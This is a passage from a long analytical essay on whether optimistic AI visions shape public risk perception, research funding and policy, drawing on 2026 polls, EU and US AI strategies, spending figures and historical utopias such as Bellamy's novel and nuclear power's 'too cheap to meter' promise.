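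A few studies come close to filling this gap. *The hype effect* reports an experiment in which 622 Americans watched news videos about AI with different amounts of exaggeration, but it examines how credible viewers found scientists and journalists afterwards. In March 2026, researchers surveyed the audience at a Harvard event before and after a talk by Soares, now MIRI's president, about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The talk was a long message from a named speaker, but it was about extinction, not an optimistic future. People who choose to attend such a talk are also not typical, and the survey had no control group.

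A better experiment would ask people to estimate, before and after reading a long text, the chance of a specific harm, such as a pathogen designed with AI killing more than a million people by 2045. Five groups would be enough to distinguish between the main explanations.

| What people read | What a careful reader's estimate of the danger should do |
|---|---|
| A long article on another subject | Stay the same |
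| A vivid utopia of several thousand words | Stay the same, or rise if the reader now expects powerful AI sooner |
| The same utopia with its conditions and losers included | The same as above |
| The same benefits in plain prose | The same as above |
| A report that outside testers tried and failed to get help with a pathogen from an AI model | Fall |

The last group tests whether people respond to real evidence. Without it, a researcher who found that the utopian message had no effect couldn't tell whether readers had reasoned well or stopped paying attention.

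Researchers would also need to ask separately how much risk people are willing to accept. To measure distraction, they could let people choose three articles to read from a list of ten, so that reading about one subject means giving up another. Instead of asking who would sign a petition, they could offer to send each person's letter to a legislator and record who writes one. That would link each person's action to the text they read, which wasn't possible with the Change.org signatures.

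Researchers could test the effect of repetition by having half of each group read a new, similar piece every week for two months. A second experiment could test whether the speaker matters by attributing the same utopian piece to an AI company's chief executive, a university scientist with no stake in the company, or no one. A final round of questions three months later would show which effects lasted.

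Size is the main obstacle. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2.6-point change in a yes-or-no answer that 64 percent of people normally give, each group would need about

2 × 0.64 × 0.36 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.026² ≈ 5,300 people

Battiston and colleagues had roughly half that number in each group, which helps explain why their optimistic result is so fragile. If researchers asked people for percentages before and after reading the message, and the two answers correlated at 0.7, they would need only about half as many participants as with a single round of questions.

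If the vivid utopia lowered the pathogen estimate about as much as the testers' report did, critics would have a clear case of distortion. If the estimate didn't change but people became willing to accept more risk, defenders could reply that the utopia had changed what people wanted without changing their judgment of the danger.

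## Does the public want the futures that AI companies describe?

In November 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies would count as success, and most disliked them. Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reported in *Building an unpopular world* that 65 percent opposed a world without work, 20 percent welcomed it and 15 percent were unsure. Sixty-seven percent took a negative view of a future run by AI, 68 percent wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 72 percent opposed legal rights for AI. Fifty-eight percent said they would press a button that would stop AI from advancing.

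Teslo calls this a rejection of "AI gone right". People who work on AI safety put most of their effort into avoiding catastrophe, and she thinks they assume that the future will be good if they succeed. She argues that if the public dislikes the successful outcome too, companies are asking people to accept a risk of extinction in exchange for something they don't want. A senior Anthropic researcher puts that risk above 10 percent.

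Teslo's account of the bargain leaves out some of what people would get. The headline results concern work, power and the status of machines, and she limits her conclusion to the social and economic side of the vision. Someone can dread a world without jobs and still want AI to cure a parent's cancer. Some of the questions also don't match what company leaders promise. Musk says that work will be optional, not that it will disappear, and no leader discussed so far has made legal rights for AI a headline promise.

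### How much do the answers depend on the wording?

The button result probably overstates how many people want AI to stop, because someone who wants slower development has to choose between pressing the button and leaving AI alone. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll that offered Americans four options. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Even if everyone in the first group would press the button, about six in ten of those who asked only for a slowdown would also have to press it to reach the button poll's 58 percent. The two polls had different samples, so this is a rough comparison, but CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same preference for slowing AI without stopping it.

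Answers to questions about harm depend heavily on whether people are offered a middle option. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, and 53 percent chose harm. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a similar question that let people answer "equal amounts", and 52 percent did.

Answers to questions about speed vary much less between polls. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), published in October, describes an AP-NORC poll in which almost the same share said AI is moving too fast as in the Pew survey, although nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave a definite answer.

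Blue Rose Research's slide deck *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) contains two quite different measures of optimism.

| Subject | Poll | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI | Gottfried and colleagues | Too fast 63%, about right 19%, too slow 2%, not sure 16% |
| Speed of AI | AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Harm or good | Quinnipiac University | More harm 53%, more good 34% |
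| Harm or good | Gallup | More harm 39%, equal 52%, more good 9% |
| AI's long-term impact on society | Blue Rose Research | Optimistic 18%, pessimistic 39%, not sure 29% |
| The future development of AI | Blue Rose Research | Optimistic 44%, pessimistic 41% |

The share of optimists is 26 points higher in the last row than in the row before it, far more than the two or three points of sampling error in polls of this size. The question about society seems to have had another answer that the slide omits, since the three listed add up to only 86 percent. Some of the difference may also be real, because a person can expect the technology to develop well and society to handle it badly.

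*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the technology think tank ITIF, accuses Blue Rose of burying the even split and leading with alarming numbers. The criticism is fair for some questions. One asked people to choose between helping American workers and letting tech companies "profit while eliminating jobs", and unsurprisingly 58 percent chose the workers and 20 percent the companies. The deck ends by testing which messages raise support for Democrats, so readers have good reason to check its results against other polls. But ITIF calls the 44–41 split the actual public sentiment and ignores the 18–39 result in the same deck. Its charge that Blue Rose primed people with talk of a "rigged" economy before asking about AI also looks weak because, according to the deck, Blue Rose asked the question about rigging in a December survey and its main AI questions in separate surveys in January and March.

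The evidence that people dislike the idea of a workless world is stronger than the button result. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes another Blue Rose survey, in which 12,000 Americans imagined robots and AI doing almost all paid work. Young people and non-voters were the most attracted to the freedom to pursue their own interests, but even among them, fewer than 30 percent thought such a world would be a good thing. Respondents strongly supported the idea that jobs provide dignity and purpose.

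It is less clear whether people object to losing work or to losing wages. In the March deck, 54 percent wanted the government to make sure that workers displaced by AI had good new jobs, and only 17 percent preferred direct payments. That suggests money alone would not satisfy many people. But some respondents might have chosen jobs because they doubted that the payments would continue.

The preference for human control is also fairly robust, though milder than the Blue Rose figures suggest. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports an August survey in which people were somewhat comfortable giving AI a role, as long as it did not make the final decision. An "AI-run future" takes that decision away from people, so someone who would accept AI as an adviser can still sincerely reject that future.

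### What benefits do people expect?

Many Americans already believe the scientific and medical part of the utopia. CBS News found them optimistic about scientific advances and worried about jobs. In May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults what AI companies were trying to do. Seventy-one percent said the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, and 78 percent said they were trying to gain more power for themselves. These groups must overlap by at least 49 points, so about half the country or more thinks the companies want both, which is a more sophisticated view than the companies or their fiercest critics usually present.

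RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It* reports that more than 60 percent of respondents agreed, at least to some extent, that AI would enable widespread progress that nobody can yet anticipate. More than 70 percent did not trust AI to make ethical decisions.

People's experience with AI is positive on balance. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 percent of adults use chatbots, and that 30 percent of all adults say chatbots help their productivity while 5 percent say they hurt it. Yet 40 percent expect AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, and only 16 percent expect it to be good. People are less pessimistic about the effect on their own lives, which 31 percent expect to be bad and 23 percent expect to be good.

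If these polls are right, the public is already hopeful about biology, where Amodei's 2024 essay is strongest, and most worried about work, where the essay has no clear answer.

### Why haven't the promises won people over?

Americans have become less enthusiastic about AI during years of utopian talk. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, up from 37 percent in 2021, and only 9 percent were more excited than concerned. People may distrust the speakers, they may understand the vision and dislike it, or events that have little to do with speeches may have changed their minds.

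If distrust is the main cause, people should like the promised futures but doubt the people promising them, and a more trusted speaker should persuade more people with the same words. Distrust is certainly common. Quinnipiac's pollsters found that 74 percent of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. According to the March deck, 56 percent distrust statements by leaders in government and technology that AI's productivity will benefit everyone, and 67 percent distrust their assurances that AI will not cause widespread job losses.

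But people believe some of what executives tell them. Gallup found that 79 percent expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs within ten years, which fits Musk's forecast that work will become optional. They seem to accept that machines will take over jobs but doubt the promise that everyone will share the gains.

The second explanation is that people understand the vision and dislike it. If so, they should object even when a pollster tells them to assume it comes true, and more detail should put them off further. Teslo favours this explanation. She thinks these futures appeal as stories but not as places to live, because people sense that they would lose the leverage their labour now gives them. Some researchers call this loss "gradual disempowerment". Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, assumes instead that freeing everyone from drudgery is a very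 attractive story that the industry has told badly. The Blue Rose surveys count against this view, since most people reject the workless world itself.

It is still a stretch to say that people understand the vision. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 percent of registered voters think human extinction from AI is likely, while only 6 percent name AI as one of their two top issues. People who have thought little about a subject may be reacting just to a phrase like "world without work". Respondents who do picture that world may imagine it run by companies they distrust, in which case their dislike of it is partly distrust of those companies.

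If events moved opinion, it should have changed when and where those events happened, and the dates fit this quite well. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Question records from the Pew Research Center (2026) show that the share of concerned Americans rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent by early August 2023, and it has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. Andreessen published his manifesto in October 2023, and Altman's and Amodei's essays came a year later, so these texts can't have caused the rise, though they didn't reverse it either.

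Average concern about AI has been flat since 2023, but among adults under 30 it rose from 39 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 56 to 47 percent. Over the same two years, the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent. Fear about starting a career may explain the difference between the age groups better than the essays do, since the same essays were available to both.

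Opinion also varies by country. In a survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries, discussed in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026), half of Americans and 46 percent of Britons said AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35 percent in continental Europe, where many people were undecided. Dessewffy notes that Europe has not yet had a wave of job losses blamed on AI, or the same fights over data centres. Sixty-three percent of Americans said a data centre next door would be bad news, at least twice the share in the European countries. In a January poll for Climate Power (2026), a campaign group, Americans who expected AI to have a bad effect on energy prices outnumbered those who expected a good one by 16 points.

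The other explanations predict the same pattern across countries. Americans and Britons hear company leaders in their own language and their own news, so they have had more chances to distrust them and to dislike what they propose. People may also judge AI by what they already thought of technology. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries and found that general optimism about science and technology was the best predictor of thinking AI is good for humanity. They sorted people into eleven groups by their wider values, and between 49 and 62 percent of each group viewed AI favourably. Coolness towards AI is therefore not a universal response to utopian talk.

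Polls can't settle what causes public hostility to AI, as one incident illustrates. In May 2026, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026), a Florida property executive told a graduation audience that AI was the next industrial revolution, and the crowd booed. A graduate might have booed because she distrusted the executive, didn't want such a revolution, or couldn't find a job. Even a poll that asked her about all three the next day couldn't identify the reason, because her distrust might have caused her dislike of the revolution, or the other way round. The affect heuristic could also be behind all three answers.

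Polls also can't show what people would think if nobody had promised them anything. Gallup found that the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, and then rose to 39 percent. We can't tell from these figures whether the essays contributed to the fall or the rise. To separate distrust of the companies from dislike of the future they describe, a researcher could present the same workless world to everyone and randomly vary whether a few companies or all citizens equally own the machines. If people mainly distrust the companies, citizen ownership should make the same future much more popular.

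### Can a utopia reveal what its authors intend?

The public can learn something even from a utopia it dislikes, because the description is evidence of what the people describing it want. A company that wants machines to do nearly all paid work is more likely to praise a world without jobs than a company that wants machines to assist workers. A reader who hears such praise should therefore think it more likely that the company means to replace people, even if she learns nothing about whether it will succeed or how dangerous the attempt would be.

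Teslo's essay opens with an interview in which Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, predicted that nearly everyone on Earth will become permanently unemployable and depend on government welfare. "People should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI," Lin said. The prediction may be wrong, and one employee doesn't speak for the company, but listeners learned how someone developing AI expects it to affect them. They can now object before it happens, and whether their objections should slow development is a question about consent.

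This kind of disclosure is limited because authors choose what to put in a utopia. Lin's bluntest remarks came in an interview, not in a polished essay about abundance. For disclosure to matter, the public also has to care enough to respond. AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance in the Blue Rose deck, although it had risen more than any other issue in a year.

Cave argues that people must decide which transformations they want, which requires more than accepting or refusing a future that someone else has written. Change Research came closer to this in *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026), for which nearly 1,000 voters wrote what people should do for a living and a sense of purpose if AI keeps taking over more work. Many wrote about caring for other people, which they thought machines could not replace, and others recommended skilled trades. Some questioned whether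 income should depend on a job.

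## Do promises about AI move research money and policy?

Promises about AI probably move money and official attention, but most of the evidence shows only that promises and spending have grown together, which would also happen if technical progress were causing both. Public dislike of the promised futures does little to weaken this effect, because a fairly small number of investors, ministers and heads of research agencies decide where the money goes. They often have to choose before anyone knows whether a technology will work, so they rely heavily on what its promoters tell them and on whether experts believe those claims.

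### How a promise becomes a requirement

The sociology of expectations studies decisions of this kind. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, called expectations "generative" because they guide what people do, make the work look legitimate and attract investment. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that new ventures depend on expectations most before a product reaches the market, when it still needs funding but hasn't been shown to be useful.

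In 1998 Harro van Lente, one of Borup's co-authors, and Arie Rip described how a promise can become an obligation. Computer chips are an example. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he predicted that this would continue for at least a decade. Engineers used the prediction to work out what each new generation of chips would need. Industry roadmaps later attached dates to those needs, which turned a possibility into a target that suppliers had to meet. Companies and governments set aside money to develop the technology that was still missing. Each manufacturer kept up because it expected its rivals to be on schedule and to take its customers if it was late. The doubling continued for decades, though at a slower pace, partly because so many people spent money on the assumption that it would.

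Altman's remark that ten gigawatts of computing power might cure cancer is a brief example of this process, because it already ties the promise of a cure to a requirement that somebody has to fund.

Rivals may join even if most of them doubt the promise. Suppose two countries are each deciding whether to spend $10 billion on AI. (These numbers are invented.) If the technology delivers, the country that started first gains $40 billion from its head start. A country that never invested, and whose rival did, loses $100 billion through dying industries and military weakness. A country that follows its rival pays its $10 billion and avoids the loss. If a government thinks the promise has a probability p of coming true, going first is worthwhile only when

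40p > 10, or p > 0.25

but following a rival is worthwhile when

100p > 10, or p > 0.10

If two governments each see a 15 percent chance that the promise of AI is sound, neither will invest. If a new minister in one of them raises that estimate to 30 percent, both will invest, with the second following the first even though its own view of the technology hasn't changed. The number of countries with an AI strategy is therefore weak evidence that the promise is sound, because some may only be following others.

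A promise still has to persuade someone to act first. In *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, Joly thinks this takes an urgent problem that the technology could solve and the support of specialists in the field. He also noticed that promoters tend to tell investors that a technology is a complete break with the past while telling worried citizens that it is nothing unusual. Andreessen did something similar in 2023, when he compared AI with a toaster in June and wrote in October that it would multiply human intelligence.

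Joly also worries that officials' duties conflict when concerns arise about a technology. A minister who has promoted it is also supposed to protect the public from it.

### Visions held by whole states

Governments can do more than companies to carry out a vision, because they can tax, regulate and build. In a 2009 comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea, Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared vision of a good society that a country hopes to reach through science and technology. They argued that states put such visions into practice by choosing priorities, allocating funds and investing in infrastructure.

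Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, applied the idea to official AI documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. They found nearly the same story in all four countries, in which AI is a historic change that is coming anyway and a country that hesitates will fall behind. A German strategy paper warned that "the fast beat the slow". In this story, the country also needs strong leadership because nobody knows exactly what AI will bring. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this is not quite consistent, since leaders have little to decide if nobody can stop AI.

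The national strategies described very different futures. French leaders wrote about medicine, clean transport and human dignity, and German ones about manufacturing and ethics. The Trump administration of the time promised to remove barriers so that industry and workers could reach their potential. The Chinese government wanted systems that could detect changes in public psychology early and help keep society stable. Many French readers would find the Chinese planners' ideal future alarming, which is a good reason to ask whose utopia a strategy describes.

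Bareis and Katzenbach argue that governments help to bring about the AI futures they promise by backing them with money and rules, and that this may lead to lock-in, where changing course becomes too hard. A minister who has promised results also has a reputation to protect. The argument is plausible, but their study can't confirm it, because they read documents closely and did not track later spending. All four countries had also decided to pursue AI, so the study had no country without such a vision for comparison.

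American policy since then allows a rough test. Bareis and Katzenbach found that the Biden administration kept the Trump administration's story about national leadership in technology. Yet in October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The two administrations told much the same story but made opposite rules, so the story can't have determined the rules. It may have influenced policy more subtly, since neither president seriously considered slowing AI down.

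*Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026) offers rare evidence of what officials intend. The researchers analysed 22 European strategies, observed three drafting committees over six months and interviewed three people. They conclude that the drafters chose their rhetoric deliberately. The strategies contrast hope with fear of falling behind or of harm to create urgency. The researchers did not measure how readers felt or what anyone did as a result. Their finding suggests that experiments on purely optimistic messages are a poor guide to government rhetoric, which usually also warns of a threat.

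International bodies don't always write this way. In *WHO and artificial intelligence*, Tucker (2025) examined eight reports on the future of health technology that the World Health Organization published between 2021 and 2024. The reports rarely mentioned superhuman or world-changing AI, and did so only in their introductions, to explain why the work was urgent. The rest covered particular uses of AI and their problems, such as bad data, bias and missing infrastructure. An organisation can apparently use the excitement to get attention and then plan for something much more modest. But the WHO's overall attitude to AI became more positive during the Covid-19 pandemic, so its sober reports don't show that the promises had no effect on it.

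### From a speech to a policy in Brussels

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a budget conference that the Commission had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 but now expected it in 2026. More than 200 scientists and scholars signed a letter asking her to retract such claims. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) explains the letter's argument that she was repeating the claims of technology executives, which are "manifestly bound with their financial imperatives and not rigorous science".

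Her forecast has held up better than the letter's criticism of it. In 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and it is hard to deny that this approaches human reasoning, at least in mathematics. The letter's complaint about her sources does not depend on how the forecast turned out. An official who relies on people with something to sell may be right about this year's claim and wrong about the next one, with no way to tell the difference.

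Shrishak and Birhane also argue that the speculation has become policy. In its AI Continent plan, the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". Its Apply AI strategy recommends an "AI first" policy, under which organisations consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic or policy decisions. This looks like an example of van Lente and Rip's cycle, because something an organisation could try has become something it is expected to consider. But considering AI does not commit an organisation to adopting it, so Shrishak and Birhane go too far when they say the strategy imposes AI on people regardless of merit.

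The costs they list are poor evidence of the rhetoric's effect. The Commission expects to spend about €7 million over three years on GPT@EC, its own generative AI project, which is little for an institution of its size. The project uses cloud contracts for which the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million between 2020 and 2024, before von der Leyen's speech. The AI Continent plan also came out a month before the speech. If executives' promises influenced the plan, they did so earlier and through other people, and nobody has traced how.

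The plan to triple Europe's data centre capacity within five to seven years is a better candidate for lock-in. Data centres already used 22 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2024. Once a company has built a data centre and connected it to the grid, a government that loses faith in AI can't easily get the money or the power station back.

### The American plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. Its introduction promises "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance" all at once, and claims that the country that leads in AI will set the world's standards. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe a similar accelerationist story, in which regulation threatens innovation and a country's advantage over its rivals.

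The provisions mostly fit the introduction. The administration proposed faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI to allies, and less AI funding for states whose rules it considers burdensome. It also wanted to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations were holding AI back. *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025) reports that the White House science office planned to do this in September, and that its head, Michael Kratsios, contrasted the European Union's broad AI law with an American preference for sector-by-sector rules. Kratsios had made such promises for years. At a White House summit in 2018, he told industry leaders that Americans could "take hold of the future and make it our own".

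The plan also contains measures that a worried reader would want, including research on understanding and controlling AI systems, government tests of advanced models for national security risks, and screening of synthetic DNA orders at institutions that receive federal research money. People who read only the introduction would probably not expect these measures. Officials promised a renaissance in the plan, but they also wrote that AI could help someone make a pathogen.

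The order of events again makes it hard to attribute the policy to the rhetoric. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office and asked for the plan three days later, with instructions to strengthen American dominance in AI. The plan's promises therefore justified a direction he had already chosen. Earlier promises may have helped him choose it, but so may campaign donors, rivalry with China, his party's general dislike of regulation and the success of American AI companies.

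*Setting the Agenda for AI*, a study of US AI policymaking, suggests why the public's lack of enthusiasm for AI has had so little effect. It found that ethics received a good deal of attention in federal documents and discussions, but often as part of broader concerns about innovation and geopolitical competition. The public did not appear to play a key role, despite many calls for it to take part.

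### What happened when legislators received a story

Only an experiment can show that a message changed what officials did. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, ran one in late 2021 with an AI think tank. They emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices an invitation to a webinar on AI policy, and each office received one of six versions at random. The emails either told a story, offered expert information with a fact sheet, or only described the think tank. Each kind had one version about economic and technological competition and one about ethics. The researchers then recorded who clicked the links and who registered for or attended the webinar.

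Stories raised engagement by 34 percent over the plain description, and expert information raised it by 28 percent. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective, which surprised them because AI is so technical. Messages about ethics did as well as messages about competition. Offices engaged more in states with well-resourced legislatures and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI.

These percentages are relative, so they may describe small changes. If 5 in 100 offices responded to the plain email, for example, a 34 percent increase would mean fewer than 7. Clicking a link also doesn't show how a legislator will vote. The experiment shows that a story can get a legislator's attention for AI as well as facts can, but it didn't test utopian stories, such as one about a cure for cancer. Schiff and Schiff give as examples the rivalry between the United States and China and the wrongful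 arrest of Robert Williams, whom police had misidentified with facial recognition software.

Research on other subjects suggests that a story's effect depends on the topic and on who tells it. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five trials of emails about addiction. In the first two, legislators clicked on a fact sheet significantly more often when the sender told a story about their own experience or motives. But in four similar trials about climate change, a plain email got more clicks from American policymakers than versions with emotional language, numbers or social pressure.

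*Limits of Lobbying* (2023) reports four field experiments in two state legislatures in which lobbying had no detectable effect. It also cites a 2020 experiment in which phone calls from an interest group's staff did not make legislators more likely to support the group's bill, although there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. If these results apply to AI, a company's vision may influence lawmakers more by getting voters to call them than by impressing them directly. The polls suggest that most of those voters would ask for slower development.

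Lobbying by AI companies may still work. Four experiments can't cover what a large company does over several years with donations, former officials on its staff and the promise of a data centre in a legislator's district.

### What the spending figures can show

In November 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for a single quarter, twice as much as a year earlier. About 93 percent of it, or roughly $108 billion, came from data centres. No comparable figure exists for safety research, because AI companies don't publish what they spend on it. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the largest government bodies that test advanced models, had a budget of about £66 million a year, less than Nvidia's data centre business took in every two hours that quarter.

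The comparison exaggerates the gap. Companies have their own safety teams, the same chips run both safety tests and chatbots, and much safety research needs few chips. But even if the world spent fifty times the British institute's budget on safety, the total would be only about 1 percent of Nvidia's data centre revenue at its present annual rate.

A ratio of 100 to 1 isn't evidence of what rhetoric did, because a similar ratio would probably exist even if no executive had ever promised to end disease. A business that buys AI to write its software keeps the benefit. If it pays for research that makes a catastrophe less likely, everyone benefits, including competitors who paid nothing, so each business has a reason to leave the cost to others. To blame the promises for part of the gap, a researcher would have to show that they changed the ratio.

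Totals for AI funding may also overstate its growth. Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, argue that from 2023 entrepreneurs, academics and charities had to present their work as a contribution to AI, or as a criticism of it, to get money, and that funders changed their own priorities for fear of being left behind. They base this on their knowledge of the field and don't measure it. If they are right, some of the apparent growth in AI funding is relabelled work. A laboratory that wrote software to find tumours in 2021 and called it AI in 2023 would raise the total without receiving an extra dollar. Totals for safety funding have the same weakness, because a project on software bugs can be relabelled as AI safety.

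### Which came first?

Promises about AI could attract money, real results could produce both the promises and the money, and companies that have already raised a lot could make bigger promises to justify it. All three probably happen. Cryptocurrency and the metaverse, a network of virtual worlds, are a useful comparison with AI. Vertesi and colleagues note that by 2022 technology investors had plenty of cash and had failed to build markets around either one. Then ChatGPT came out, and money poured into AI.

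The metaverse shows that a vision alone can move a great deal of money. Zuckerberg renamed his company after it in 2021 and spent tens of billions of dollars on a future that few customers wanted. But he controls Meta, so he had few other people to persuade. Hardly any governments wrote metaverse strategies, and rivals lost interest fairly quickly. AI had a product that hundreds of millions of people soon chose to use. The same investors, with a similar taste for grand futures, got very different results from the two technologies, most likely because only AI worked.

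This is only one comparison, and the promises about AI may still have increased the spending or brought it forward. Results also usually need interpretation. A good chatbot does not prove that disease will end in ten years, and an investor who pays for disease research because chatbots are good is relying on someone's account of how one leads to the other. Amodei's 2024 essay gives such an account for biology, but its effect on funding is unknown.

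A research agency could measure how promises affect grant reviews quite cheaply. It could take real applications, write two versions of each opening paragraph, one with a vivid account of the benefits and one without, and randomly assign them to reviewers who see the same scientific plan. If the vivid versions scored higher, the agency would know by how much and could decide whether to remove such paragraphs before review.

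### Pacing despite the promises

Some of the people who made promises about AI tried to change course in 2026, which suggests that such promises don't lock people in as firmly as some critics fear. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development deliberately. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with the support of Altman, Hassabis and Musk, and in November he announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

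So far these promises are mostly words. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Governments have done less than the companies' statements might suggest. An American bill to ban superintelligence, introduced in September, has not become law, and the European Union has postponed its main requirements for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028. Spending on chips has kept rising.

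The invented example of the two countries shows how leaders can sincerely ask for a slowdown while barely slowing down themselves. Suppose both governments are now spending $10 billion and still see a 15 percent chance that the promise comes true. If they stopped together, each would save its $10 billion. A government that stopped alone would save the same amount but face an expected loss of $15 billion, so both keep spending.

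## Did earlier technological utopias hide the risks?

Some promoters of earlier technological utopias hid serious risks, others announced them, and a few were wrong mainly about the price or the date. These older promises have had decades to succeed or fail, so they are better evidence of how promoters handle bad news than promises about AI, whose outcome is still unknown. But they don't reliably show how often grand promises lead people to neglect danger, because people tend to remember a promise for how it turned out.

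### Movements that sold a picture

In 1888 the American journalist Edward Bellamy published *Looking Backward*, a novel about a man who falls asleep in Boston in 1887 and wakes up in 2000. The nation now owns all industry, everyone receives the same income, and people retire at 45. Readers founded a club in Boston that year, and within about three years there were more than 160 across the country. They called themselves Nationalists because they wanted to nationalise industry. They helped win a Massachusetts law that let towns run their own gas and electricity works. But many members then joined the new People's Party, and the clubs had faded by the middle of the 1890s.

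Edward Bellamy openly described the harsh parts of his utopia in *Looking Backward*. One character explains that a man who can work but refuses to will be kept in solitary confinement on bread and water until he gives in. Workers can't vote for president until they retire. Bellamy thought these arrangements sensible, but he gave readers who disagreed enough detail to object. The English socialist William Morris disliked the book enough to write a rival utopia, *News from Nowhere*. But Bellamy skipped over the transition, which in the novel happens entirely without violence because public opinion was ready for it.

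The Technocracy movement emerged in 1932, when nearly a quarter of American workers were unemployed. Howard Scott and a group of engineers at Columbia University argued that machines had made money and prices obsolete. They wanted engineers to run the economy and hand out certificates based on energy, and they thought adults would need to work only about sixteen hours a week. Newspapers covered them eagerly for a few months. Then critics attacked the group's figures, reporters found that Scott had exaggerated his qualifications, and Columbia cut its ties with him in January 1933. His organisation survived for decades without gaining power.

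The technocrats warned at length about the danger of keeping the existing economy, which they expected to collapse, but they said much less about how citizens could remove a bad engineer.

Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist, argued in *The Colonization of Space* (1974) that people could build pleasant, self-sufficient homes in space within two decades without harming anyone. His *Space Colonies* (1976) described a colony of 10,000 people that could be in orbit by 1990. The colonists would pay for it by building satellites that supplied the Earth with cheap solar power. His admirers founded the L5 Society in 1975, naming it after a point in the Moon's orbit where a colony could stay in place. NASA paid for some studies. The society's lobbying helped keep the United States out of a 1979 treaty on the Moon, which members feared would prevent private development of space.

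The weak point in O'Neill's plan for space colonies was the cost of launches. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, his 1977 book assumed that a Space Shuttle launch would cost $10 million. By 1981 the subsidised price for commercial customers started at $38 million, and a 1985 estimate put the full cost as high as $180 million. O'Neill had taken his figures from NASA, which was promoting the Shuttle, so his plan depended on NASA's promises. Governments never paid for the colonies, so few people lost much.

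### Nuclear power

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". He chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. He also foresaw an end to great famines and a much longer lifespan. The phrase became famous, and defenders of the industry later argued that he meant fusion, which was then a secret research project. *Too Cheap to Meter*, by the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shows that this is unlikely. Strauss's papers contain no sign that he meant fusion, and a few days after the speech he answered a question about ordinary reactors by saying that such power might be "close at hand".

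The phrase probably won little support for nuclear power. Congress had already opened the industry to private companies before Strauss spoke, and electricity executives disowned his prediction. One called it a myth, because fuel makes up only a small part of a customer's bill. Strauss had also told his audience that he was speaking for himself, not the government, though this is now mostly forgotten.

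Companies wanted protection from lawsuits. The Multinational Monitor (1986), a magazine critical of big business, reported that a General Electric representative threatened to stop work on an early commercial reactor unless Congress limited the company's liability. While considering this, Congress asked for a study of the worst possible accident, which the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published in 1957 as WASH-740. According to the study, a reactor that lost its coolant and then its safety systems might kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage.

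Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that September. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021) explains that the law was meant to make money available to victims and to remove the fear of enormous claims that kept companies away. The law capped liability at $560 million, with the government paying $500 million of that. The cap was 8 percent of the property damage in the AEC's own worst-case estimate.

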